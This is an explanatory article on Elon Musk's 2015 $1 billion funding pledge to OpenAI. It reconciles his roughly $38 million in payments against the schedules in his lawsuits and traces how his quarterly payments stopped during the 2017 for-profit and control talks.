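# Elon Musk's funding pledge to OpenAI and the end of his payments

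## The $1 billion pledge of December 2015

OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Four people founded it: Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX; Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC); Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google. Musk and Altman became co-chairs. At the launch, OpenAI announced that its funders had committed $1 billion. Musk had already told Brockman and Altman privately that he would cover whatever part of that sum others did not give. The announcement and this offer together make up the pledge. By a federal court's count, Musk gave about $38 million, and his regular payments towards running costs stopped in 2017. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman over the organisation's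 turn to profit-making, and the jury trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

### Why OpenAI needed donors

OpenAI (2015) said in its launch post that being a nonprofit without financial obligations would let its researchers concentrate on doing good. But a nonprofit has no shares to sell to investors, and OpenAI had little to charge customers for because it planned to share any patents with the world and encourage its researchers to publish. It therefore had to rely on gifts.

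Staff pay was the most pressing expense. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a chronological compilation of the founders' published correspondence, shows that on the morning of the launch Altman warned Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The first offers had been for $175,000, and OpenAI added $100,000 to each the day after the launch. Even so, Brockman reported two months later that Facebook had verbally offered one founding member about $1.25 million a year.

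### Pledges, donations and intermediaries

A pledge is a promise to give money later, whereas a donation is money already given. Reporters covering OpenAI confused the two on the first day.

Under American tax law, gifts to a new organisation normally become tax-deductible only once it has tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Until then it can rely on a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations on its behalf, so a donor can give money before the intended charity receives it. YC.org, a charity connected with Y Combinator, was OpenAI's fiscal sponsor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Musk first gave through YC.org, on OpenAI's instruction, after YC.org assured him that it could pass the funds on.

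Once OpenAI had its tax exemption, Musk switched to giving through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose sponsor, here the investment firm's charitable arm, owns the money. The donor takes the tax deduction in the year of the contribution. The donor cannot take the money back but may later advise the sponsor on where to send it, though the sponsor has no legal duty to follow the advice.

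A donor who has only pledged money still owns it and can decline to pay. Paying into a donor-advised fund permanently gives the money to charity, but no particular charity has received it yet, and the donor can still decide not to recommend a grant. Such a payment therefore fulfils no part of a pledge to OpenAI until the fund's sponsor passes the money on. The court noted that neither side in Musk's case could point to an occasion when an intermediary had failed to do so.

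### From $100 million to $1 billion

Altman first raised the idea of an AI laboratory with Musk in May 2015. In June he suggested a five-person governing group and a way of paying researchers, and Musk replied that he agreed with everything. Those early messages contain no overall budget.

On 20 November Altman described a Delaware nonprofit, still under the working name "YC AI", with himself, Musk and Sutskever on its board. In a reply that OpenAI (2024) published in a December post about the dispute, Musk asked for more independence from Y Combinator and wrote that the structure "doesn't seem optimal". He suggested that an ordinary business corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

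Musk proposed the billion-dollar figure two days later, on Sunday 22 November 2015. Brockman had spoken to him by phone, and at 6:11 that evening he emailed Musk an early draft of the launch post, copying Altman. He asked for comments on the tone, which he hoped would appeal to researchers. Musk replied at 7:48, asking for a text that was less about Y Combinator and more inviting to the general public. He also wrote that a figure of $100 million would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, and proposed that OpenAI announce $1 billion in committed funding instead. He added "This is real" and "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

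Altman and Brockman had at first planned to raise $100 million, according to the account OpenAI (2024) gave that March, a few days after Musk first sued. Brockman's covering email contains no sum, so the figure presumably appeared in the draft or had come up on the phone. The lawsuit gave OpenAI an interest in showing that the billion was Musk's idea, but Musk's email supports its account on this point.

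Musk gave advice about publicity and offered money in the same few lines. He justified the larger number by how the smaller one would sound, and did not argue that the laboratory needed a billion dollars for its work. This reading fits a message he sent Altman on 8 December, in which he pressed for a better opening paragraph and wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." A researcher choosing between a Google salary and a job at an untested nonprofit would want to know that the nonprofit could pay its staff for years. A billion dollars offered that assurance in a way that $100 million perhaps did not.

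Besides suggesting wording, Musk's email offered to cover the difference, which gave the founders some ground for calling the sum a commitment. Without that offer, he would have been proposing that OpenAI announce money it might not have. In the body of its March 2024 post, OpenAI quoted a shortened version of the passage that left out "This is real". The omission hardly helped OpenAI, since those words make Musk's offer firmer.

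### The launch announcement

Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI in a post on 11 December 2015. It listed nine funders, six of them individuals: Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator and the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. The others were Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business; the Indian technology company Infosys; and YC Research, a nonprofit research group set up by Y Combinator. OpenAI wrote that all nine "are donating to support OpenAI" and that "these funders have committed $1 billion", although it expected to "only spend a tiny fraction of this in the next few years".

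That qualification was realistic. The post introduced nine staff, including Brockman and Sutskever. If all nine had earned the $275,000 that became the founding team's standard salary, they would have cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.25% of the announced sum. Early figures for computing, the other large expense, were also modest by comparison. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

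The qualification also meant that outsiders could not tell in the first years whether the funders were keeping their word. OpenAI planned to spend only a small part of the promised sum in that period, so it had no need to collect the rest, and slow payments would have looked the same whether the donors were holding back or waiting.

Reporters began simplifying the pledge on the day of the launch. Fortune (2015) wrote that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of "the $1 billion donated" and attributed this to the announcement, in which OpenAI had described the money as "committed".

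### Three versions of the promise

Three different claims about the $1 billion have since run together, and they would bind Musk to very different amounts.

OpenAI's public post named nine funders and gave a single total of $1 billion for their pledges. Musk was third on the list. Going by the post alone, he owed a share of that total, but the post did not say how much.

Musk promised Brockman and Altman that he would make up any shortfall in the $1 billion. If the other funders provided $300 million, he would provide $700 million; if they provided the whole billion, he would owe nothing. But "provide" is ambiguous. Musk may have meant that he would top up the other funders' commitments so that OpenAI could honestly announce $1 billion, in which case his share was fixed on launch day, whatever the others later paid. He may equally have meant cash, in which case his share would grow each time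 another funder failed to pay. "This is real" fits the first reading somewhat better, because he was assuring his colleagues that they could publish the number, while "provide" favors the second. Nothing else in the email shows which he meant. In its motion for summary judgment, which asked the judge to decide the claims without a trial, OpenAI (2025) linked the private exchange to the public announcement by referring to a proposal by Musk and then stating that it had "accordingly" announced the $1 billion.

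Coverage of the trial most often describes the pledge as a personal promise by Musk of up to $1 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that the nonprofit said at its launch that Musk had committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion. The launch post contains no such statement. The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand* also says that he pledged "up to $1 billion" when OpenAI was founded. Ruwitch (2026), writing for NPR, omits the "up to" and reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed the point that Musk had pledged $1 billion.

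This third version describes the upper limit of the backstop, the amount Musk would have owed if nobody else had given anything. It is misleading as a description of what he promised because it leaves out the eight other funders whose money would have reduced his share. These reports do not quote Musk agreeing to it. After the judge told him to answer, he conceded the amount he had paid: "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." He also argued that his reputation and ideas had been worth a good deal to OpenAI, which does not address how much he had promised.

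Musk personally promised funding in writing, and the amount depended on what the other eight had promised or paid.

### Terms, schedule and conditions

The launch post gives the $1 billion only as a total, without a figure for any funder. It also does not specify whether the companies on the list had promised money or services, and a cloud-computing business might well have meant services. Contributions from all donors between 2016 and 2020 came to about $133.2 million, according to the tax filings that OpenAI cited in its 2025 motion, but that total does not show what each funder had promised.

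Neither document includes a payment schedule. The phrase "the next few years" referred to OpenAI's spending, and Musk's email gives no deadline for his payments or the others'. The closest thing to a timetable is his later payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, a rate at which $1 billion would have taken fifty years to pay.

Musk and OpenAI disputed, among other things, whether he attached conditions to the money he actually gave. Musk says he gave on the fundamental terms that OpenAI would be open source (making its technology freely available) and would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI says he made general gifts to a charity whose mission he liked. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question for trial. The sentence in which Musk offered to cover the rest of the billion contains no condition,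 and two days before writing it he was leaning towards a business corporation with a nonprofit beside it.

However, the opening paragraph that Musk drafted on 8 December described OpenAI as a nonprofit with no obligation to generate financial returns, so he had embraced the form by the time the pledge became public. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware the same month, committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left it considerable discretion over when to do so.

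No formal agreement between Musk and OpenAI has come to light, and OpenAI disclosed none when it applied for tax exemption in 2016. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 April that Musk had acknowledged in court that no contract governed his donation. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he testified. "What more do you need to know?" He said he had relied on his understanding of the founding mission and on a reading of the corporate charter.

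## What Musk paid, and why the totals differ

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to a 15 January 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That is a little under 4% of the $1 billion pledged. The court listed the figure among the undisputed facts but only outlined the payments: $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, $12.7 million for OpenAI's office space between September 2016 and September 2020, and a last payment on 14 September 2020. Before the order, Musk had published higher totals, including one of $100 million, while OpenAI had said only that he gave less than $45 million.

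### Five quarterly payments and four years of rent

The order does not give the number of quarterly payments, but the totals suggest about five. Subtracting the $12.7 million of rent payments from $38 million leaves $25.3 million, which is five payments of $5 million plus a remainder small enough that it could be rounding. Musk cannot have paid in every quarter of 2016 and 2017, because eight payments would have come to $40 million, more than he gave in total. Courthouse News, a legal news service, reported from the trial that the quarterly payments lasted about one year, which is close to this estimate.

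The court also found that Musk provided just under $10 million after he resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018, all of it for office space. About $28 million must therefore have come earlier, made up, by the court's figures, of the $25 million in quarterly payments and roughly $3 million in rent. So Musk gave nearly three-quarters of his total contribution in the first two years or so.

Musk's testimony roughly fits this. According to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*, he told the jury that he had paid $5 million a quarter and about $3 million a year in rent for "some period of time", possibly through 2020. He also said he gave over $10 million after his co-founders reassured him in the autumn of 2017 that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

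### The route of the money

Musk's gifts reached OpenAI through other charities. His federal *Complaint* (2024), filed that August, alleges that the first $10 million went to YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, which wired it to OpenAI once OpenAI had its tax exemption. The allegation is made "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff thinks it is true but cannot vouch for it first-hand. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's personal money, testified that he helped make all the donations at Musk's direction. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), covering the trial live, reported that the lawyers showed him a summary of about 60 donations.

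A gift made through an intermediary has at least two dates, one when the donor pays the intermediary and another when the intermediary pays OpenAI. The totals for Musk's payments and OpenAI's receipts could therefore differ in a given year. Over the whole period they should be nearly equal, provided that the intermediaries passed everything on.

The rent is harder to trace. Musk's state-court *Complaint* (2024), filed in San Francisco in February and later withdrawn, says that he leased OpenAI's first office, in the city's Pioneer Building, through a company called Musk Industries LLC and paid the monthly rent. The court, however, described the whole $38 million as money that reached OpenAI through YC.org and the donor-advised funds. Both accounts could be right if the funds made grants to OpenAI that covered what it owed for the building, but neither document says that they did.

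### Musk's schedule of payments

The most detailed account of the payments is a schedule in the August 2024 complaint. It lists 53 payments from 27 May 2016 to 14 September 2020, totaling $44,563,500. The schedule does not label any of them as a quarterly payment or as rent, but their sizes and dates suggest three groups: large payments, small and mostly monthly payments, and three entries dated 1 January 2017.

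| Year | Large payments | Small, mostly monthly payments | Entries for 1 January 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $15,000,000 | $426,000 | – | $15,426,000 |
| 2017 | – | $1,599,000 | $17,868,500 | $19,467,500 |
| 2018 | – | $3,580,000 | – | $3,580,000 |
| 2019 | – | $3,480,000 | – | $3,480,000 |
| 2020 | – | $2,610,000 | – | $2,610,000 |
| All years | $15,000,000 | $11,695,000 | $17,868,500 | $44,563,500 |

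Most of the schedule agrees with the court. The five large payments of 2016 total exactly $15 million, equal to three quarterly payments, and the first three total exactly the $10 million that went through YC.org. The small payments are almost certainly the rent. They start at $142,000 in October 2016, settle at $290,000 a month in 2018, and stop on the day the court gives for Musk's last payment. The small payments from 2018 to 2020 total $9.67 million, which matches the court's "just under $10 million", although $680,000 of that came in January and February 2018, on or before the day Musk resigned.

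The schedule also supports Musk's testimony about what he gave after the reassurances. Altman wrote on 21 September 2017 that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and the entries after that date total $10.46 million, all of it apparently for rent.

The schedule lists three payments on 1 January 2017, of $700,000, $1,140,000 and $16,028,500, which together make up 40% of its total. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had the money wired, but that day was a Sunday and a public holiday, when American banks do not send wires. The schedule also has no payments between 27 January and 18 July 2017, when one would expect both rent and quarterly payments. Presumably whoever compiled it had totals for 2017 without exact dates and entered them under the first day of the year.

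### What could explain the gap

If the court's $38 million is right, the schedule's total is about $6.6 million too high, and the error is very probably in those three entries. They add up to $17.9 million and the rest of the schedule to $26.7 million, so a $38 million total would leave only $11.3 million for them. Two further quarterly payments would account for $10 million of that, and rent for the months missing from early 2017 would account for most of the remainder.

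Birchall's summary gives some support to this reading. Fifty of the schedule's 53 entries have ordinary dates. Replacing the other three with two quarterly payments and five monthly rent payments would bring the total to 57, close to the 60 or so donations the jury saw. The match is only approximate because a quarterly payment could arrive in two instalments, as at least one in 2016 evidently did.

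The $6.6 million surplus remains unexplained. The court did not reconcile its total with the schedule, and Musk's complaints contain no note on the three entries. His staff may have counted some money twice, once when it entered an intermediary and again when it left. Or Musk may have put money into a donor-advised fund with OpenAI in mind and never recommended the grant. Both explanations are guesses. Rent does not account for the surplus, because each total already includes it. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes the $38 million as quarterly donations and rent payments together.

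The four Teslas that Musk gave in 2017 can't account for the difference either. At $150,000 each, a generous guess, they would have been worth $600,000 in total. Musk offered free cars to Sutskever and others at OpenAI during that year's talks about a for-profit company, and he told the jury that he had paid full price for them, Bloomberg reported. The two sides had agreed before the trial that the cars were a donation to OpenAI. Lopatto and Robertson noted that this contradicted Musk's testimony earlier in the day, and that a document sent to Musk confirmed the values of the donation. The distinction has some importance because a car given to a researcher is a personal present, not a charitable gift to OpenAI. Either way, the Teslas are best counted separately from the cash, since the quarterly payments and the rent already account for $37.7 million of the court's rounded total.

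### The published totals, from $100 million down

Musk wrote on X in 2023 that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI, and the news site Semafor reported the same amount. Later that year he put the amount at about $50 million. Neither figure came with a breakdown. The larger one is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's accounts, because it would be 75% of all the donations OpenAI reported receiving between 2016 and 2020.

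The totals became more precise after Musk sued. In the February 2024 complaint, he claimed more than $44 million and gave figures for most of the years: over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017, about $3.5 million in 2018 and $3.48 million in 2019. These match the yearly sums in the schedule he filed in August, so both complaints use the same count. The schedule evidently includes the rent, so adding rent to the $44 million would count it twice. The February complaint can suggest a higher total because it introduces the rent with the words "in addition" after stating the $44 million.

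OpenAI answered the first complaint within a week, writing in a post of 5 March 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. "Less than $45 million" is true of both Musk's figure and $38 million, although readers could easily take it as confirming Musk's figure, and OpenAI may have meant it that way. OpenAI's other numbers fit $38 million better. OpenAI reported $133.2 million in donations for 2016 to 2020. If Musk gave $44.6 million of that, everyone else gave $88.6 million, which is less than the $90 million in the post. If he gave $38 million, the others gave $95.2 million. The comparison is suggestive at most, since the post covers the nonprofit's whole history and may include gifts from after 2020.

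By January 2026 Musk's side had moved to the lower figure, putting his contribution at $38 million in that month's damages claim, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Gave $38 mn to Start OpenAI*. The financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, an expert witness for Musk, calculated Musk's contributions, according to Burke's *Elon Musk seeking up to $134 billion from OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). The court also used $38 million in its order that month, and Musk repeated the figure under oath in April.

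The best available figure is $38 million. Both sides accepted it after exchanging documents, even though Musk had good reason to prefer a larger one. The $44.6 million total is backed by a dated list, but the list is weakest for the entries that account for the difference between the two totals.

### His share of the donations

OpenAI's tax filings show that the nonprofit received $133.2 million in its first five years. Musk's $38 million is about 29% of that, and his own higher count would make his share 33%. In both of his 2024 complaints, Musk claimed to have contributed the majority of OpenAI's funding in its "first several years". On either count, that is wrong for 2016 to 2020 as a whole.

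It may be right for a shorter period. In early November 2017 Musk met Brockman and Sutskever to discuss fundraising, and Brockman took notes, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). According to the notes, Musk complained that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions" and had thought he would be "one piece". The notes are Brockman's summary of a conversation in which Musk was arguing that nobody would give a nonprofit the billions it needed, so 70% may have been a rough number he used to make his point. OpenAI did not correct the figure in its commentary on the notes.

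The two percentages are consistent because they cover different periods. According to the court's figures, Musk had given close to $28 million by the time of the meeting. If this was 70% of the cash, donors had given about $40 million in total, about $12 million of it from people other than Musk. These other donors would then have given about $83 million more by the end of 2020, while Musk added about $10 million in rent. His share would have fallen from 70% to 29% mainly because most of the other donors' money arrived after his had slowed.

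Yearly totals would settle whether Musk was right about the 70%. In its 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI gave only the five-year sum and blacked out the next passage, where the breakdown appears to begin. Musk claimed in his complaints that he was the largest single donor in both 2016 and 2017, a weaker and more plausible claim than the 70%. The court more cautiously described him as one of OpenAI's largest donors from the start.

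### What the other named funders gave

Musk also complained at the November meeting that "there are all these names on the website and they haven't contributed," in Brockman's paraphrase. Brockman did not record which names Musk meant. Musk did mention a "Dustin" who had donated, presumably the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was not among the nine funders in the launch post.

Altman is the only one of those nine whom Musk has singled out in court for giving too little. In his August 2024 complaint, Musk alleged that Altman had promised to make meaningful contributions of his own but gave far less. The complaint doesn't include the amount Altman promised or the amount he gave. OpenAI credits Hoffman with covering salaries and operations when Musk withheld money in 2017. Neither side's public filings give a figure for Brockman, Livingston, Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys or YC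 Research, so they don't show whether Musk's remark applies to any one of them.

Subtracting Musk's $38 million from the total in the tax filings leaves about $95 million from all other donors between 2016 and 2020. The eight other funders in the launch post therefore gave at most that much together, and less if the sum includes Moskovitz's money. Including Musk, the nine funders had delivered at most about 13% of the $1 billion in cash by the end of 2020, though free or discounted computing from a company such as Amazon might not be counted in the donations.

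## How the quarterly payments stopped, and who filled the gap

Musk made his last $5 million quarterly payment in May 2017, according to a deposition that Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported from the trial. That fits the schedule in his complaint, which has no dated entries for that spring. If he had kept paying every three months, the next payment would have been due around August, and by then he and his co-founders were negotiating over a for-profit company.

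### How the for-profit talks began

The talks grew out of the cost of computing. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever emailed Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should expand as soon as possible from 600 to 5,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips researchers use to train AI systems. He put the cost at up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million for running it over the next year. Musk's $20 million a year would have covered this but left little to pay OpenAI's 55 staff. Sutskever expected hardware spending to keep growing exponentially, and he asked to discuss where the money might come from.

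That discussion turned to OpenAI's structure the next day. After a meeting with Musk on 13 July, Brockman wrote to Shivon Zilis, an adviser and go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk had said the nonprofit form was right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. In the timeline OpenAI published in December 2024, this is the first conversation after the launch in which Musk and the others considered changing the structure. Musk had already written to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, in 2016 that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move".

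According to Brockman's summary, Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about GPUs, and he planned to ask someone in Sun Valley to donate. This was two months after his last quarterly payment. He doesn't seem to have decided to cut OpenAI off, since he was approving new spending and looking for other donors, though he may already have wanted others to take over part of the cost.

On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and combine research with hardware. On 11 August, an OpenAI program beat leading human players at the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" and wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step.

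The same month, Birchall emailed Musk to ask whether to keep withholding the quarterly payments. Musk answered "Yes", according to *How Elon Musk Squeezed OpenAI*, Wired's report on his cross-examination.

### The control dispute and the email of 20 September

Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the new company's equity, to be its chief executive, and to appoint four directors while his co-founders appointed three. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he expected this to change quickly as other investors joined. Two days later, Birchall registered a company for the purpose on Musk's instructions. According to Bloomberg, Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days.

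On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they had made a mistake in nearly accepting the proposed terms. They said the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Musk replied the same day that they should either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would no longer fund OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" by paying for their start-up. In a second message he added that he was not asking them to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer.

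The quarterly payments never resumed, even though Altman and Brockman expressed support for the nonprofit structure soon afterwards. Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. He agreed at the time to "continue to donate and advise", according to the court's January 2026 order (reproduced in FindLaw's *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*), but from then on he paid only the rent.

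### When the halt began

Reports from the trial disagree about whether Musk stopped paying before the control dispute or because of it. Wired wrote that he stopped in the spring of 2017, "months before these negotiations started", referring to the September emails about board seats. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that his regular donations ended after his co-founders refused him control at a meeting in late August.

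Wired dates Musk's last payment to May. He paid every three months, so he had not withheld anything until the next payment was due, which would have been around August, or July at the earliest if he paid early in each calendar quarter. The talks about a for-profit had started by 13 July, well before the board-seat emails. So Musk made his last payment about two months before the talks began, but he probably missed his first payment while they were going on.

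TechCrunch's order of events may also be wrong. Brockman testified that Sutskever had brought Musk a painting of a Tesla as a friendly gesture. When the others refused him control, Musk said "I decline", picked up the painting and asked when they would be leaving OpenAI. TechCrunch's next sentence, about the donations, is its own summary, not a quotation from Brockman. In August, Birchall asked whether to *continue* withholding money, which implies that he had already held some back. If he asked before the meeting, the refusal cannot have started the halt, but Wired did not give the day he asked.

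The negotiations continued after the August meeting. On 4 September Zilis was still reporting Musk's demands for equity, and on 13 September Musk praised the discussions and told Sutskever and Brockman, "I have a really good feeling about this." If TechCrunch has the month right, his co-founders refused him twice, with more bargaining in between.

In a second email, Birchall wrote that a payment had been "ready to go out" when he heard that Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that the payments were "on pause until they came to terms on the right path". Musk's staff had therefore prepared the payment as usual before he stopped it. Field, Robertson and Lawler (2026) gave no date for the email but placed it during the discussions of the for-profit that Musk wanted. July or August 2017 is most likely, since his staff would have had little reason to prepare a payment much earlier and Musk confirmed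 the withholding in August.

Musk had not made a quarterly payment for four months when he sent his email of 20 September. The email reads like an announcement that he was cutting off the money, but it continued the existing halt and changed the conditions for ending it. Earlier, Musk was withholding the money until the founders agreed on a path. Now Brockman and Sutskever had to commit to staying, and the only path he offered them within OpenAI was the nonprofit.

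### Rival explanations of the halt

In March 2024 OpenAI wrote that Musk withheld funding in the middle of the discussions about a for-profit, which it dated to late 2017. But his payments had stopped by August, so discussions that late could not explain why. OpenAI later published a timeline that dated the agreement on a for-profit to the summer, with messages to support it, which makes the explanation much more plausible.

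OpenAI's lawyers went further at the trial and argued that the halt was a way to put pressure on OpenAI. Savitt asked Musk whether he knew that cutting off most of OpenAI's funding would put it under financial strain just as it needed more computing, and Musk answered that he had been losing faith in OpenAI. Birchall's email about the pause is good evidence that Musk tied the money to the outcome of the talks. It is weaker evidence that he was using the money to get control, because "the right path" could mean many things besides his own share and title. OpenAI (2025) said in its counterclaims that Musk left because he was refused control and that he never came close to meeting the $1 billion commitment, but the passage does not link the refusal to the date of the halt.

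Musk may also have had a more ordinary motive, which neither side seems to have put forward: he was waiting to see which kind of organization he would be funding. Altman acknowledged in his testimony that Musk was proposing to invest heavily in the new company, and gifts to the nonprofit would not have bought him shares.

Musk says he stopped the payments because he lost confidence in OpenAI. He told the jury that he grew concerned about its direction around 2017 and started to lose trust in the team. Bloomberg reported that the "final straw" came when his co-founders went back on what he thought they had agreed. He said he concluded that they wanted a for-profit in which they would own as much as possible. OpenAI also relied on his deposition, in which he said he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled".

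Musk seems to have lost confidence in OpenAI's prospects before he lost confidence in his co-founders. He had doubted since 2016 that OpenAI could catch up with DeepMind, and those doubts could explain why he paused the payments in the summer. There is less evidence that he distrusted his co-founders by then. In August he was urging them towards the next step, and a week before the "final straw" he wrote that he was really impressed with the quality of the discussion. He may have had private suspicions, but the messages from those weeks suggest he expected to reach a deal. Distrust explains his refusal to resume payments after 20 September much better than it explains the summer pause.

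According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to show their commitment by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and signing an agreement not to recruit colleagues away. OpenAI says he might have resumed funding if they had accepted. They never did, because they doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and feared that Musk would start a competitor anyway. This is OpenAI's version, published during the lawsuit, but it would explain why Altman's and Brockman's friendly words about the nonprofit did not restart the payments.

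### How Hoffman covered the shortfall

At the old rate, Musk would have paid another $10 million by the end of 2017, in August and November. OpenAI wrote in its March 2024 post that Reid Hoffman "bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations". It didn't say how much he gave or when, or whether this was a new gift or an early payment of money he had already promised.

If Musk really had supplied 70% of the cash by early November 2017, Hoffman had paid less than about $8 million by then, enough to replace one quarterly payment and part of another. All the donors other than Musk would together have given about $12 million. That total included $3.75 million that Altman testified he gave when OpenAI started, according to Bloomberg, and donations from Moskovitz. The estimate depends on Musk's 70% figure, and Hoffman may have paid more later in the winter.

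Altman testified that the halt left OpenAI in "a very tough position", with "an extremely short runway of cash", meaning that it would soon run out of money at the rate it was spending. "We were kind of running the org on a shoestring," he said. But Musk testified that, as far as he knew, the end of his donations had never left OpenAI unable to cover a critical expense.

OpenAI could pay its bills because Hoffman stepped in, but it could still have had only a few months' money in the bank. Brockman wrote in his notes of 6 November that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", which suggests that the lack of money had not yet slowed the research. But he was working out what to tell Musk, and may have wanted to sound less dependent on him than OpenAI was.

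### The plan to raise money without Musk

Brockman and Sutskever decided in November to try raising more money for OpenAI as a nonprofit before changing its structure. Brockman wrote in his notes that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018. He hoped that two demonstrations, a robot hand and a program that could play full five-against-five Dota, would put OpenAI in a "totally diff world". The longer-term target was $10 billion.

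They presented the plan to Musk that month. He thought the target impossible and predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw it. By Brockman's account, Musk had already tried hard to interest "gates", presumably Bill Gates, who had not even stopped by the office. Musk still encouraged them to go ahead, and offered to give donors any title they liked and to reduce his own. Brockman also testified about a meeting over whiskey at Musk's mansion about other ways to fund OpenAI. According to *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, Wired's report on that testimony, those involved agreed on what to avoid but had few ideas for alternatives.

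OpenAI considered an initial coin offering, in which it would have sold newly created digital tokens to the public to raise $10 billion. This would have required a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk congratulated the others on a successful fundraise, agreed to the coin offering and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. He changed his mind on 31 January, writing that the offering would cause "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved. OpenAI says its own enthusiasm had also faded by then.

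In the same email, Musk wrote that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google". The only ways forward he could see were to greatly expand OpenAI, which would need far more donations and a stronger board, and to greatly expand Tesla's AI work. He did not offer to restart his own payments. Brockman answered that the people he and Sutskever had been talking to were interested in donating and had a "very large appetite for investments".

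A few days later Musk forwarded a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use the company as "its cash cow". The suggestion came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired for Tesla. Karpathy argued that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google under its existing funding structure. OpenAI's leaders rejected the merger, and Musk resigned that month. Altman testified that Musk's departure raised new questions about OpenAI's funding.

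### What OpenAI raised in 2018, and from whom

OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered Altman's testimony. That was a third of Brockman's upper estimate of what it would need, but more than Musk gave in all his years as a donor. Even if the total includes the rent Musk paid that year, about $3.6 million by his own schedule, other donors gave some $46 million, more than twice what his quarterly payments would have brought in.

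Lopatto and Field listed OpenAI's major donors without amounts, and did not make clear whether the list covers 2018 alone:

- the Aphorism Foundation, which is Hoffman's;
- Fidelity Charitable;
- Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video-game company Valve;
- the Good Ventures Foundation, which is Moskovitz's;
- Amazon Web Services;
- Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried founded.

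Fidelity Charitable sponsors donor-advised funds, so its name on the list does not show who gave the money. The entry could cover one donor or several, and Musk may well have been one of them, since he gave partly through a Fidelity fund. Counting the whole entry as money from other people could therefore overstate how much of the gap they filled.

Only Hoffman and Amazon Web Services appear both on the list and among the nine funders at the launch. Brockman, another of the nine, had written in emails that he would donate $100,000 but never did, TechCrunch reported. In an exchange with Newell that came up at the trial, Musk wrote that he still gave OpenAI "some financial support" but had lost confidence that it could gather the resources to compete with Google.

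The immediate shortage seems to have passed by the end of 2018. On 17 December Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". Nine days later Musk told the founders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI turned to investors for sums of that size. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary, and Altman told Musk that "Reid and Vinod", presumably Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, had led the first investment round. That July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, as much as the entire 2015 pledge, in return for rights to up to $20 billion of the subsidiary's profits.

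## The pledge and the payments in Musk's lawsuit, 2024–2026

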